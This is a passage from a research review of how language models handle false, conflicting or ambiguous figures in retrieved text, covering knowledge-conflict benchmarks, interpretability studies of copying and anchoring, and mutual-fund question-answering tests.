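All the values here use the pooled base; those in the last two columns would be about twice as high on the earlier table's base. The improvement comes from picking the right cases, since replacing answers at random until the model rejected correct documents equally often gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 improved by similar amounts, but Llama 3 rejected far more correct documents (18.8% on the pooled base).

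Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong. Half the cases in this test had a wrong document. For GPT-4o, the calibrated rule gains more than it loses only if the document is wrong in at least a quarter of conflicts, a share that only a very bad archive would reach. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which tests newer decision rules on the same data, also found that their ranking depends on the share of wrong documents. No rule of this kind can help with a figure the model never learned.

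### When only some of the passages are false

Real searches often return both right and wrong passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The results count only the questions each model answered correctly without passages, so any error must come from adding the passages or from chance.

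Each prompt contained three passages. The correct ones came from a Wikipedia keyword search whose query included the right answer. Llama wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the right answer subtly and in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The prompt also included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. The table shows how often each model failed a question it had previously answered correctly.

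| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the drop in correct answers happened before the prompt contained anything false. With three false passages instead of none, GPT-4o answered a further 14 questions fewer correctly and Llama a further seven, while a single false passage reduced each model's total by only three. The test had so few questions that the differences between neighboring rows could easily be noise, but the overall effect of the passages was statistically significant for both models.

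The losses with clean passages probably came from passages that lacked the answer rather than from misinformation. Yigit-Sert didn't check by hand that the Wikipedia passages contained the answer, and counted any reply that didn't state the correct fact as an error. A model that looked for the answer in irrelevant text and didn't find it would therefore be marked wrong.

Ratings of how confident the answers sounded fit this explanation. Yigit-Sert scored each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.39, so most were hedged. The false passages added fewer errors than the clean ones, but they turned hedged replies into assertive wrong answers. One person assigned these ratings and apparently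 knew which passages the model had received, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

One of the few numerical questions is how many neurons the human brain has. The model answered 86 billion from memory and 97 billion when two or three of the passages were false. The false number is 13% too high, close to the 10% error in the revenue example.

### Plausible errors and instructions to ignore them

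*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) examined the effect of a false claim's plausibility separately from the effect of the instructions the model receives. The researchers tested five smaller open models and later added GPT-5.2. They started with questions for which sources give conflicting answers and kept those where a model consistently preferred one answer. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, one from the original data that contradicted it, or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible.

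An example in the rewriting instructions shows the difference. In one source, the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in 1892, and in another, it did so in 1894. The implausible version changes the date to 1752, before the United States existed.

In one task, the prompt told the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. All the questions were multiple choice with four options.

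| Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

Every model did worse with the plausible contradiction than with the implausible one, consistent with the effect of error size in *ClashEval*. GPT-5.2 lost 55.5 points with a plausible passage and 17.4 with an implausible one, although the prompt told it to ignore both. A more strongly worded instruction helped a little. Mistral-7B scored 15.3% with a neutral instruction and 23.1% with a forceful one in a separate run.

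The passages became more persuasive when Sun and colleagues added reasons to believe the contradicting answer. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 25.7% to 4.1% and Mistral-7B's from 18.4% to 6.4%. Company reports usually explain their figures in the surrounding text ("driven by higher volumes in Asia"). If the effect extends to numbers, such commentary would make a false figure harder for a model to reject.

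The opposite instruction also failed. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one, so memory still affected its answers. However, because the sources disagree on these questions, the "plausible contradiction" is sometimes true. The scores measure whether a model followed its instructions, so a low score doesn't always mean it ended up with a false belief or answer.

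Newer models obeyed instructions much better in one test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. When told to use only the document, all five gave its answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

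GPT-5.5 may be better than GPT-5.2 at following such instructions, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence with a randomly chosen wrong name and warned the model about errors, while Sun and colleagues used passages with supporting detail and gave no warning. A financial page with a false number looks more like the passages Sun and colleagues used. An instruction to rely on memory is also of little use for a quarterly result that the model has never seen.

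### Why some studies found that models keep their memories

In earlier research, by contrast, models sometimes kept the answer they remembered. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another from the same dataset. If the altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a model might still answer Germany. Models trained on the Natural Questions dataset kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time.

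These models were versions of T5, which is much smaller than current models, and their training explains much of why they stuck with memorized answers. Longpre and colleagues had trained them to answer questions using retrieved passages that didn't always contain the answer, which rewards memorization. The models stuck with memorized answers most often when the question or its answer had appeared in training. They did so less when the training passages always contained the answer. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data nearly eliminated the problem.

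To compare models, Longpre and colleagues used a memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match the original and pₛ is the share that match the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers, which can matter when the answers are numbers. One passage originally gave the number of US farmers as 3.2 million. After the swap it read "1000 sq metres farmers", and the model gave neither figure, answering instead with 757,900, the passage's figure for agricultural workers.

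The models were especially resistant when a name or place replaced a date or number. In those cases, the ratio was at least 83% on questions close to the training data. This result offers little reassurance about financial tables, where the error is nearly always another number.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed that whether a model accepts false text depends heavily on the text's quality. They replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence, which then described London as the US capital and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington. They then had ChatGPT write a complete passage supporting each false answer. When the models were given only two such passages, the memorization ratio on questions about well-known and obscure entities was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

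A false number is usually harder to spot from the surrounding text than a false name. Changing $4.20bn to $4.62bn doesn't make the rest of the sentence read oddly. The error becomes detectable only if the passage contains related figures, such as a statement that revenue grew 5% from $4.00bn, and the model does the arithmetic. This may be why replacing the figure alone was enough to mislead the models in *ClashEval*, while replacing a name often wasn't enough in the earlier studies.

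Models also keep their memorized answers more often when a passage in the prompt supports them. With one supporting and one contradicting passage, GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%, and with two supporting passages against one it reached 91.0%. ChatGPT's ratio was 43.0% with one of each, so it didn't favor its memorized answers as GPT-4 did, but it also shifted toward whichever answer had more supporting passages. A second source therefore helps most when the model has already memorized the correct figure. Otherwise, two copies of the same misprint may outweigh one correct report.

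A model can also be less likely to follow a false document when it has already answered the question itself. In the 2026 tests on 450 questions, GPT-5.5 followed the false one-sentence document 98.4% of the time when it had only that document, and 84.0% of the time when it had first answered the question in the same conversation. The drop was larger for well-known subjects. After answering first, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 94.6% of cases for the least popular third and 71.0% for the most popular third. Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document about 96% of the time for all three groups.

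The 98.4% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 60.8%, because GPT-5.5 had initially answered only 62% of the questions correctly. A variant of the experiment allows a closer comparison. Its prompt repeated GPT-5.5's earlier answer and then gave the false document. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly. The test used names rather than numbers, and the model may have treated a bare statement as an instruction from the user. Even so, the result gives no sign that newer models stick to correct answers from memory better by default.

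Smaller details of the setup also matter. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the phrasing of the conflict alone accounts for much of the variation among open models, and Xie and colleagues shifted two models' ratios by more than 30 points by changing the order of the passages. A single percentage for how often language models follow false documents therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

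Models rarely repeat a wrong answer from memory when the document gives the correct one. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, selected questions that models had answered wrongly and gave them real passages containing the right answer. Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. They switched to a different wrong answer much more often, in about a fifth of cases for Llama 2 7B and Mixtral.

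Language models were more likely to keep a wrong answer they remembered if it also appeared in the retrieved passage. Kortukov and colleagues tested this by adding the wrong answer to the passage after the words "Unrelated text". For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. Financial reports often print last year's revenue for comparison, so the outdated figure a model remembers will often appear in the new report. These experiments used general-knowledge and news questions, so the size of the effect on financial tables is unknown.

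## What draws a model to a number in its prompt

A model may copy a number from its prompt, as when it reports the false $4.62bn as the company's revenue, or it may shift its estimate toward the number without repeating it. Psychologists call the second effect anchoring, and it happens even when the number has nothing to do with the question. Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce each effect, mostly in small open models, whose internal values anyone can read and change.

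### How copying competes with memory

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token it could write next, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Each layer has two main kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, brings in information from earlier tokens. It gives each of them a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current vector. If a head puts most of its weight on "4.62" and passes on that token's identity, the score for "4.62" rises.

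The other component, a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time and has no access to the other tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, treat it as a memory made of keys and values:

FFN(x) = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(x · kⱼ)

Here x is the current vector, each kⱼ is a pattern learned in training, and the function σ gives a larger number the better x matches kⱼ. The network multiplies the associated vector vⱼ by this number and adds the result. If the model learned the company's true revenue in training, an x that represents "this company's revenue in 2024" can match a pattern whose vⱼ raises the score for "4.20".

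Both contributions go into the same vector, so the figure with the higher total score becomes the more likely answer. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If "4.62" scores one point more than "4.20", it is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely. Many models split a number into several tokens, in which case this comparison applies at the first token where the two figures differ.

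*Memory vs. Context?* tested how deep in the network a model begins to favor either the remembered answer or the copied one, by applying the model's final scoring step to the vector after each layer. In all the model families tested, the two answers' scores separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

In practice, attention heads also supply remembered facts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed mathematically that one head can do both jobs. Their simplified model has two layers with one head each. The head in the upper layer gives an attention score of C₁ to the token it could copy and C₂ to the subject of the question. It turns them into output with strengths C₃ and C₄. The model gives the remembered answer when

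exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

Attention scores are exponentiated, so a modest difference between them can outweigh a large difference in the strength of the memory. If C₁ exceeds C₂ by 2, C₄ has to be more than 7.4 times C₃ for the model to answer from memory.

### Switching parts of the network off

Li and colleagues also removed attention heads from a real model, Gemma 2B, while asking it for capital cities. The prompt gave a false capital, either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph of supporting detail. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer in the one-sentence test. Removing two of these heads lowered that probability in the paragraph test. Removing one head raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph, so it isn't simply a "copying head" or a "memory head".

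Combining removals didn't reliably help either. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the three most helpful heads raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

Li and colleagues therefore developed JuICE, a method that runs the model twice. In the first run, it records the outputs of a few selected heads. In the second, it adds scaled copies of those outputs, using a positive scale to strengthen a head and a negative one to weaken it. They compared JuICE with instructing the model to rely on the desired source.

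| Model | Desired answer | Unchanged | Instruction | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | True fact, despite a false sentence | 11.3% | 29.6% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 2B | True fact, despite a false paragraph | 0.2% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2B | Answer given by the context | 45.0% | 47.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | True fact, despite a false sentence | 25.9% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | True fact, despite a false paragraph | 0.2% | 19.8% | 83.0% |
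| Llama 2 7B | Answer given by the context | 34.9% | 39.5% | 66.6% |

With no false context, the unchanged models answered 78.1% and 82.5% of the factual questions correctly. The false paragraph had therefore suppressed correct answers that the models could still produce, and JuICE recovered nearly all of them. The questions covered facts such as capitals, authors and company founders, and none had numerical answers. JuICE can also push a model toward either the context or its own knowledge, so someone has to decide in advance which to trust.

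Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that it takes a smaller change to a model's internal vectors to start it copying an answer from its prompt than to stop it. They put the same false answer in a sentence about the subject of the question and in an unrelated sentence, and computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors in the two cases. Adding this difference makes the model treat a relevant sentence as unrelated. Adding it at 30 times its normal size raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B answered from memory from near zero to 66% on one set of questions. A model with half as many parameters reached only 25%.

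Three times the difference, with the opposite sign, was enough to make the models copy from a vague sentence. This worked at several places in the prompt, whereas getting the models to answer from memory again worked only at the false answer's own token and made the output less fluent. Even so, copying peaked at only 34% for Gemma on the same questions. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the context if they found one, which made copying harder to stop. If a model's internal measure of relevance controls copying, a passage that names the right company and metric would presumably count as relevant enough to copy from, whether or not its figure is true.

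### Following the context more closely

*ParamMute* is meant to stop models from ignoring correct documents. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that some feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B were more active when the model's answer contradicted a passage than when it agreed. The researchers switched off the eight networks with the largest difference, then trained the model further to prefer answers supported by the passage.

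On questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, training the model and switching off feed-forward networks raised the average share of answers that matched the passage from 63.4% to 69.5%. The share that matched the wrong memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. The training alone reached 69.5% and 7.0%, so switching off the networks added little. Switching off attention instead gave 68.4% and 6.8%, which is weak evidence that the feed-forward networks in particular were responsible.

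The gain was far larger when the passages were false. ConFiQA, another set of questions, uses passages altered to contradict known facts. On its simplest questions, *ParamMute* raised the share of answers that matched the altered passage from 26.2% to 81.2%. Huang, Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement in faithfulness, but it also means the model repeated the passage's false answer about three times as often. Ordinary training on questions with passages raised the share to 78.0%.

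Li and colleagues' context tests likewise include passages with swapped answers, and count the swapped answer as correct. A method that strengthens the influence of context does so whether the figures in it are true or false. In the revenue example, it would help a model replace an outdated figure with $4.20bn, but it would also weaken any memory that might have led the model to reject $4.62bn.

### Anchoring

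Copying reproduces the number in the prompt, while anchoring shifts an estimate toward it. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 1977 when its answer from memory was 1975 and the prompt gave 1987, which looks more like anchoring than copying. In the classic 1974 experiment on anchoring in people, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants an arbitrary number, then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

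Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted this experiment for six small open models, the largest of them Llama 2 7B. A model might be told that a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower, and then asked to guess the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability the model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average answer. Across the six models, the median difference between the average answers with the high and low anchors was 7.17 percentage points. That is 13% of the distance between the anchors, compared with 36% in the human experiment, though the people and the models answered different questions.

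Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions, sampling each answer many times. Sixty questions used a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, before asking for the number. For these they measured

A = |(median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

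If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produce median answers of 1,000 and 1,900, A is 900 divided by 2,000, or 0.45. A question counted as anchored if A was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. The other 40 questions came after an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. These counted as anchored if the answers changed by more than 20% on average and the difference was significant.

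| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Larger models were much better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, but only slightly better at resisting a number in a comparison question. Such a number could reasonably influence an estimate, since a person who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 plausible. The test for irrelevant numbers measures any change in the answers, including a move away from the number, so some of the changes may come from general disturbance instead of anchoring.

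Advising the models to think carefully raised the overall share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Giving Llama a helpful background fact raised its anchoring rate for irrelevant numbers from 29.0% to 62.2%. This is worrying for retrieval, but the result comes from only 40 questions, and Qwen's rate rose much less, from 35.0% to 42.5%.

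### Where anchoring occurs in the network

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a stricter comparison. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options and put a sentence containing a slot machine's number before each. The control version replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so any difference between the two versions came from the number, not the extra sentence.

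All four models shifted their estimates toward the anchor. A high anchor moved the average estimate by 20.2% of the range of options in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but by only 2.3% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On one question, which had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49, a 20.2% shift would add about seven days to the estimate.

Anchoring also depends on how certain a model is. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) which found that confident models can resist an anchor even when their answers are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. As with copying, the strength of the model's existing belief seems to matter more than whether it is true.

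To locate the effect, Owusu and colleagues treated the model as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward networks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They ranked nodes and edges by their estimated influence on the difference in score between the correct option and the anchor. They then ran the model with the top-ranked parts set to their values from the control prompt and everything else to its values from the anchored prompt. If a small set of parts restores the control result, those parts account for most of the anchor's effect.

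The best method for ranking edges recovered 92% to 97% of the difference between the two prompts, averaged over sets of different sizes. Methods that ranked whole nodes recovered 36% to 71%. Anchoring therefore seems to travel along particular connections rather than come from a few biased components, though selecting edges also allows finer choices than selecting nodes.

The important connections began mostly in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. Huang, Bie and colleagues had also found the effect in early layers when they traced ten questions through Llama 3.1 8B.

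Within each model, about two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. They carried over less reliably between versions of a model. In the base version of Qwen with low anchors, its own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference, while those from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A correction aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

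### Irrelevant numbers in math problems

An irrelevant number can also enter a calculation as an operand. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated sentences into school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder problems from AIME25, a mathematics competition set. In a problem about how much profit Josh made on a house, the added sentence was either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint."

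They started by adding one sentence and worked up to twice as many sentences as the original problem had. The table shows the accuracy of four commercial models at that maximum.

| Model | Test | Original | Sentences without numbers | Sentences with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GSM8K | 97.4% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 96.3% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GSM8K | 97.2% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
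| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GSM8K | 96.4% | 95.6% | 93.1% |
| o3 | AIME25 | 88.7% | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | AIME25 | 25.3% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME25 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME25 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 38.0% |

Sentences with numbers lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on GSM8K and 5 to 10 on AIME25. Sentences without numbers lowered it less in every case. Small open models lost far more accuracy. Gemma 2 2B fell from 63.5% to 12.0% with numbers and to 39.6% without them, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B fell from 94.1% to 67.3% with numbers and to 90.2% without them.

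The added sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, while those without were general factual statements. A sentence from another math problem looks more like part of the task, and this, rather than the numbers themselves, could explain some of the extra errors. In one case, o3 correctly worked out that 44 ruined castles were unmanned, then calculated the total cost of a payment plan and counted some paintball guns mentioned in the added sentences. Sun, Dai and colleagues report that most errors came from solving the wrong problem.

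### From short prompts to financial reports

These experiments show that copying and anchoring can occur, but their effect sizes don't transfer directly to financial systems. The experiments that altered or traced a model's internals used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the layer-by-layer analysis in *Memory vs. Context?* included none above 32 billion. Larger models in that analysis tended to rely more on memory, but training after the initial stage pushed some model families toward memory and others toward the prompt. The commercial models in the math test are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring stray numbers.

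Prompt length also makes it harder to predict whether a model will repeat a false statement. *Memory vs. Context?* placed unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, Pythia 2.8B gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29% with none. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of text reduced the rate by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points, so the direction of the effect depended on the model. The longest filler was only 1,024 tokens, which several retrieved pages of a financial report can easily exceed.

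The kind of question matters too. Anchoring tests use questions whose answers the model can only estimate, so they are probably more relevant to forecasts and missing figures than to revenue printed on the page. The math test is closer to financial work, because most of the numbers in its longest prompts are irrelevant. But a payment plan is easy to recognize as unrelated to a question about castles, whereas a revenue table contains many figures with the same label and unit. Because the model has little memory of company figures, its main task is to choose which number to copy, and none of these experiments tested that choice among closely related figures.

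## When the figure is real but answers a different question

In the revenue example, the analyst names a year and a measure, so only one growth rate is correct. An analyst who asks only "How much did revenue grow?" could get any of three correct answers from the same figures: 5.0% for 2024, 11.1% for 2023, or 16.7% over both years. A model that picks one without saying so may give the analyst a misaligned figure, even if the search found the right report and its numbers are all correct.

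Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested this with questions about Indian mutual funds. Regulations define the variants of each fund, and fund prices are public, so the researchers could compute the correct answer for every reading of a question. They call the failure "frame collapse", meaning that the model commits to one reading of an incomplete question without establishing that the reading is right or stating which one it used.

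### One question, five returns

The question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has more than one correct answer. Every Indian fund comes in two plans with the same portfolio. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor, while the Regular plan has higher fees that include a distributor's commission. Investors can also pay in all at once or monthly, and can leave their gains in the fund or receive payouts.

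| What the investor holds | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan with payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, Rs. 5,000 paid in each month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one payment at the start | 5 years | 15.67% |

On Rs. 1 million, the difference between the first two returns is about Rs. 29,300 over three years. The investor with payouts has the highest three-year return but ends up with less money, Rs. 144.1 for every Rs. 100 invested, compared with Rs. 147.9 without payouts. The return is higher because the calculation accounts for some of the money arriving earlier.

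Yadav and colleagues count a missing detail only if it changes the answer by more than a set tolerance. Ideally, an assistant uses what it already knows about the investor. If it doesn't know the plan, it should give both returns, labeled, and ask only when it has no basis for an answer.

Frame collapse takes three forms. In a mislabel, the model uses the question's term for a figure that measures something else. In a silent reading, the figure is correct under one interpretation of the question, but the model doesn't say which interpretation it used. In an omitted condition, the model leaves out a fact about the investor that changes the answer, or applies an outdated rule.

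### A single figure with an unclear name

The first experiment used 22 questions, each with one precise and two vague wordings, and three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B). In one condition, a lookup tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label. In another, it returned a single record whose field name didn't specify exactly what the figure measured. For 14 of the 22 questions, that figure was not the quantity the user had asked for.

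On these 14 questions, the models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 with the labeled figures and 96 out of 126 with the single record. The single record didn't contain the right figure, so a model could usually avoid an error only by pointing out the problem or asking about it. The models asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers based on single records, a total that includes answers to four other questions where the record did contain the right figure.

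One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned a record with the category "Equity" and the field "growth", with a value of 84955. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million). The figure was actually the change in the funds' total assets over a month, which also includes gains and losses on their investments:

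change in assets = net inflow + change in the value of investments

The answer was 2.9 times the true net inflow, which was Rs. 29,329 crore. The other Rs. 55,626 crore in the answer would be mostly investment gains. IANS (2026) reported a matching industry inflow of Rs. 29,328.62 crore for August 2026. GPT-4.1 had some reason to assume that a lookup tool would return what the user had asked for, but "growth" is an unusual name for an inflow.

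Another mislabel reversed the answer to whether funds that invest in large Indian companies had beaten the Nifty 50 stock index. The funds had returned 8.2%, while the index had returned 7.6% on prices alone and 8.9% with dividends reinvested. Since 2018, India's regulator has required funds to use the version with dividends as their benchmark, and on that measure the funds lost. All nine answers based on the single record were that the funds had won, and three gave 7.6% as the return with dividends.

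Yadav and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, for a total of eight. Seven of the eight were wrong in 69% to 90% of these answers. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 30% and mostly flagged the problem or asked a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, was wrong in 79%, so newer models don't reliably avoid the error.

### What clearer field names fixed

Unlike the single record, the labeled data had clear names and contained the right figure. To separate the effects of these differences, Yadav and colleagues kept the single record but gave its fields accurate names, such as "aum_change_cr" (the change in assets under management, in crore) instead of "growth". They ran this test on three small open models.

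Accurate field names helped when the record described a different company, fund, plan or calculation method from the one in the question. On precisely worded questions of this kind, mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 answers. When the figure was closely related to the measure in the question, such as a change in assets for a question about net inflow, mislabels fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. On the net inflow question, they rose from six to nine out of nine. The user's wording apparently influenced the models more than the field name did.

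This evidence is weaker than the main result. The researchers split the records into these two groups after the fact, and the overall drop in mislabels on precise questions was not statistically significant in a question-by-question comparison (p = 0.11). The revised records also named the fund or company, so the new field names may not explain all of the improvement.

When Yadav and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the field each one needed, wrong answers only fell from 131 to 130 out of 558. Removing an instruction to use any data provided didn't reduce mislabels either.

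### When the model has every figure

In the second experiment, eleven current models received real price records for ten funds, with both plans labeled. When the question specified the plan and how the investor had paid in, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered every question correctly, and most of the models answered 75% to 99% correctly.

Other questions left one of these details open. Two AI models coded the answers and agreed on 713 that stated a figure. In 149 of these (21%), the answering model chose one reading without saying so, and five of the eleven models gave 140 of the 149. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the missing detail in all of their answers among the 713. The coders disagreed on some of the answers these two models gave when using tools. If every disagreement counted as an unstated choice, the rates would be up to 10% for Opus and up to 30% for Sol.

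Some questions came from an investor who had been "investing since 2021", which could well mean regular payments. All 81 silent answers to these questions assumed a single payment at the start. In the HDFC example, the same assumption would change the five-year return from 13.66% to 15.67%.

Even when models gave both plans, the layout of the data affected which one came first. In 130 of 145 such answers, the model began with the plan in the first column of the table or at the top of the search results. Swapping the order changed the leading plan in 61 of 84 matched pairs. Yadav and colleagues treat this as a less serious problem than frame collapse because both figures were present and correctly labeled. They didn't test whether readers act on the first figure they see. The order also seemed to affect how one model, Grok 4.7, described the plans. It called the Regular plan "the standard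 plan" in eight of ten answers that listed Regular first, and in none that listed it second.

### Missing facts about the investor

The third experiment used agents that could look up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices. Each agent answered two questions about selling an investment, and each answer depended on a fact that the question left out.

In the first case, an investor living outside India sells a bond fund with a gain of Rs. 52,835. The fund company must withhold tax at 30% of the gain, plus a levy of 4% on the tax:

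52,835 × 0.30 × 1.04 = Rs. 16,484

The investor therefore receives Rs. 536,350. An agent that assumes the investor lives in India withholds nothing and reports Rs. 552,835.

In the second case, an investor living in India sells a stock fund with a gain of Rs. 266,118, having already made Rs. 60,000 on shares that year. The first Rs. 125,000 of the combined gains is tax-free:

(266,118 + 60,000 − 125,000) × 0.125 × 1.04 = Rs. 26,145

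An agent that misses the earlier gain reports Rs. 18,345. One that uses the rates from before July 2024 reports Rs. 23,516.

Yadav and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in earlier trials. Mentioning the important fact in a tool's description made little difference, and Gemini looked it up in only one of ten runs. When a tool or checklist required the fact, Gemini looked it up in all ten. When the profile omitted where the investor lived, Gemini assumed India in 20 of 20 runs and never mentioned that this was missing.

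Looking up a fact didn't guarantee that the model would use it. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini always found that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 it still repeated a calculation tool's figure for residents. GPT-4.1 retrieved the required facts in all ten runs and got every answer wrong. In one case, it left out the tax, although it could state the 30% withholding rate when asked directly. In the other, it used a tax rule that had changed after its training data ended. Adding the current rule to the prompt corrected all five runs, but when a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 repeated the tool's figure in all five.

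Two newer agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked up the missing facts without a reminder and answered correctly in all 20 runs between them. With only ten runs per model, on two questions, each could still plausibly fail up to 28% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had also done badly when given a single unclear record, so a model that gathers facts carefully can still misread a field.

### Whether an AI judge catches the error

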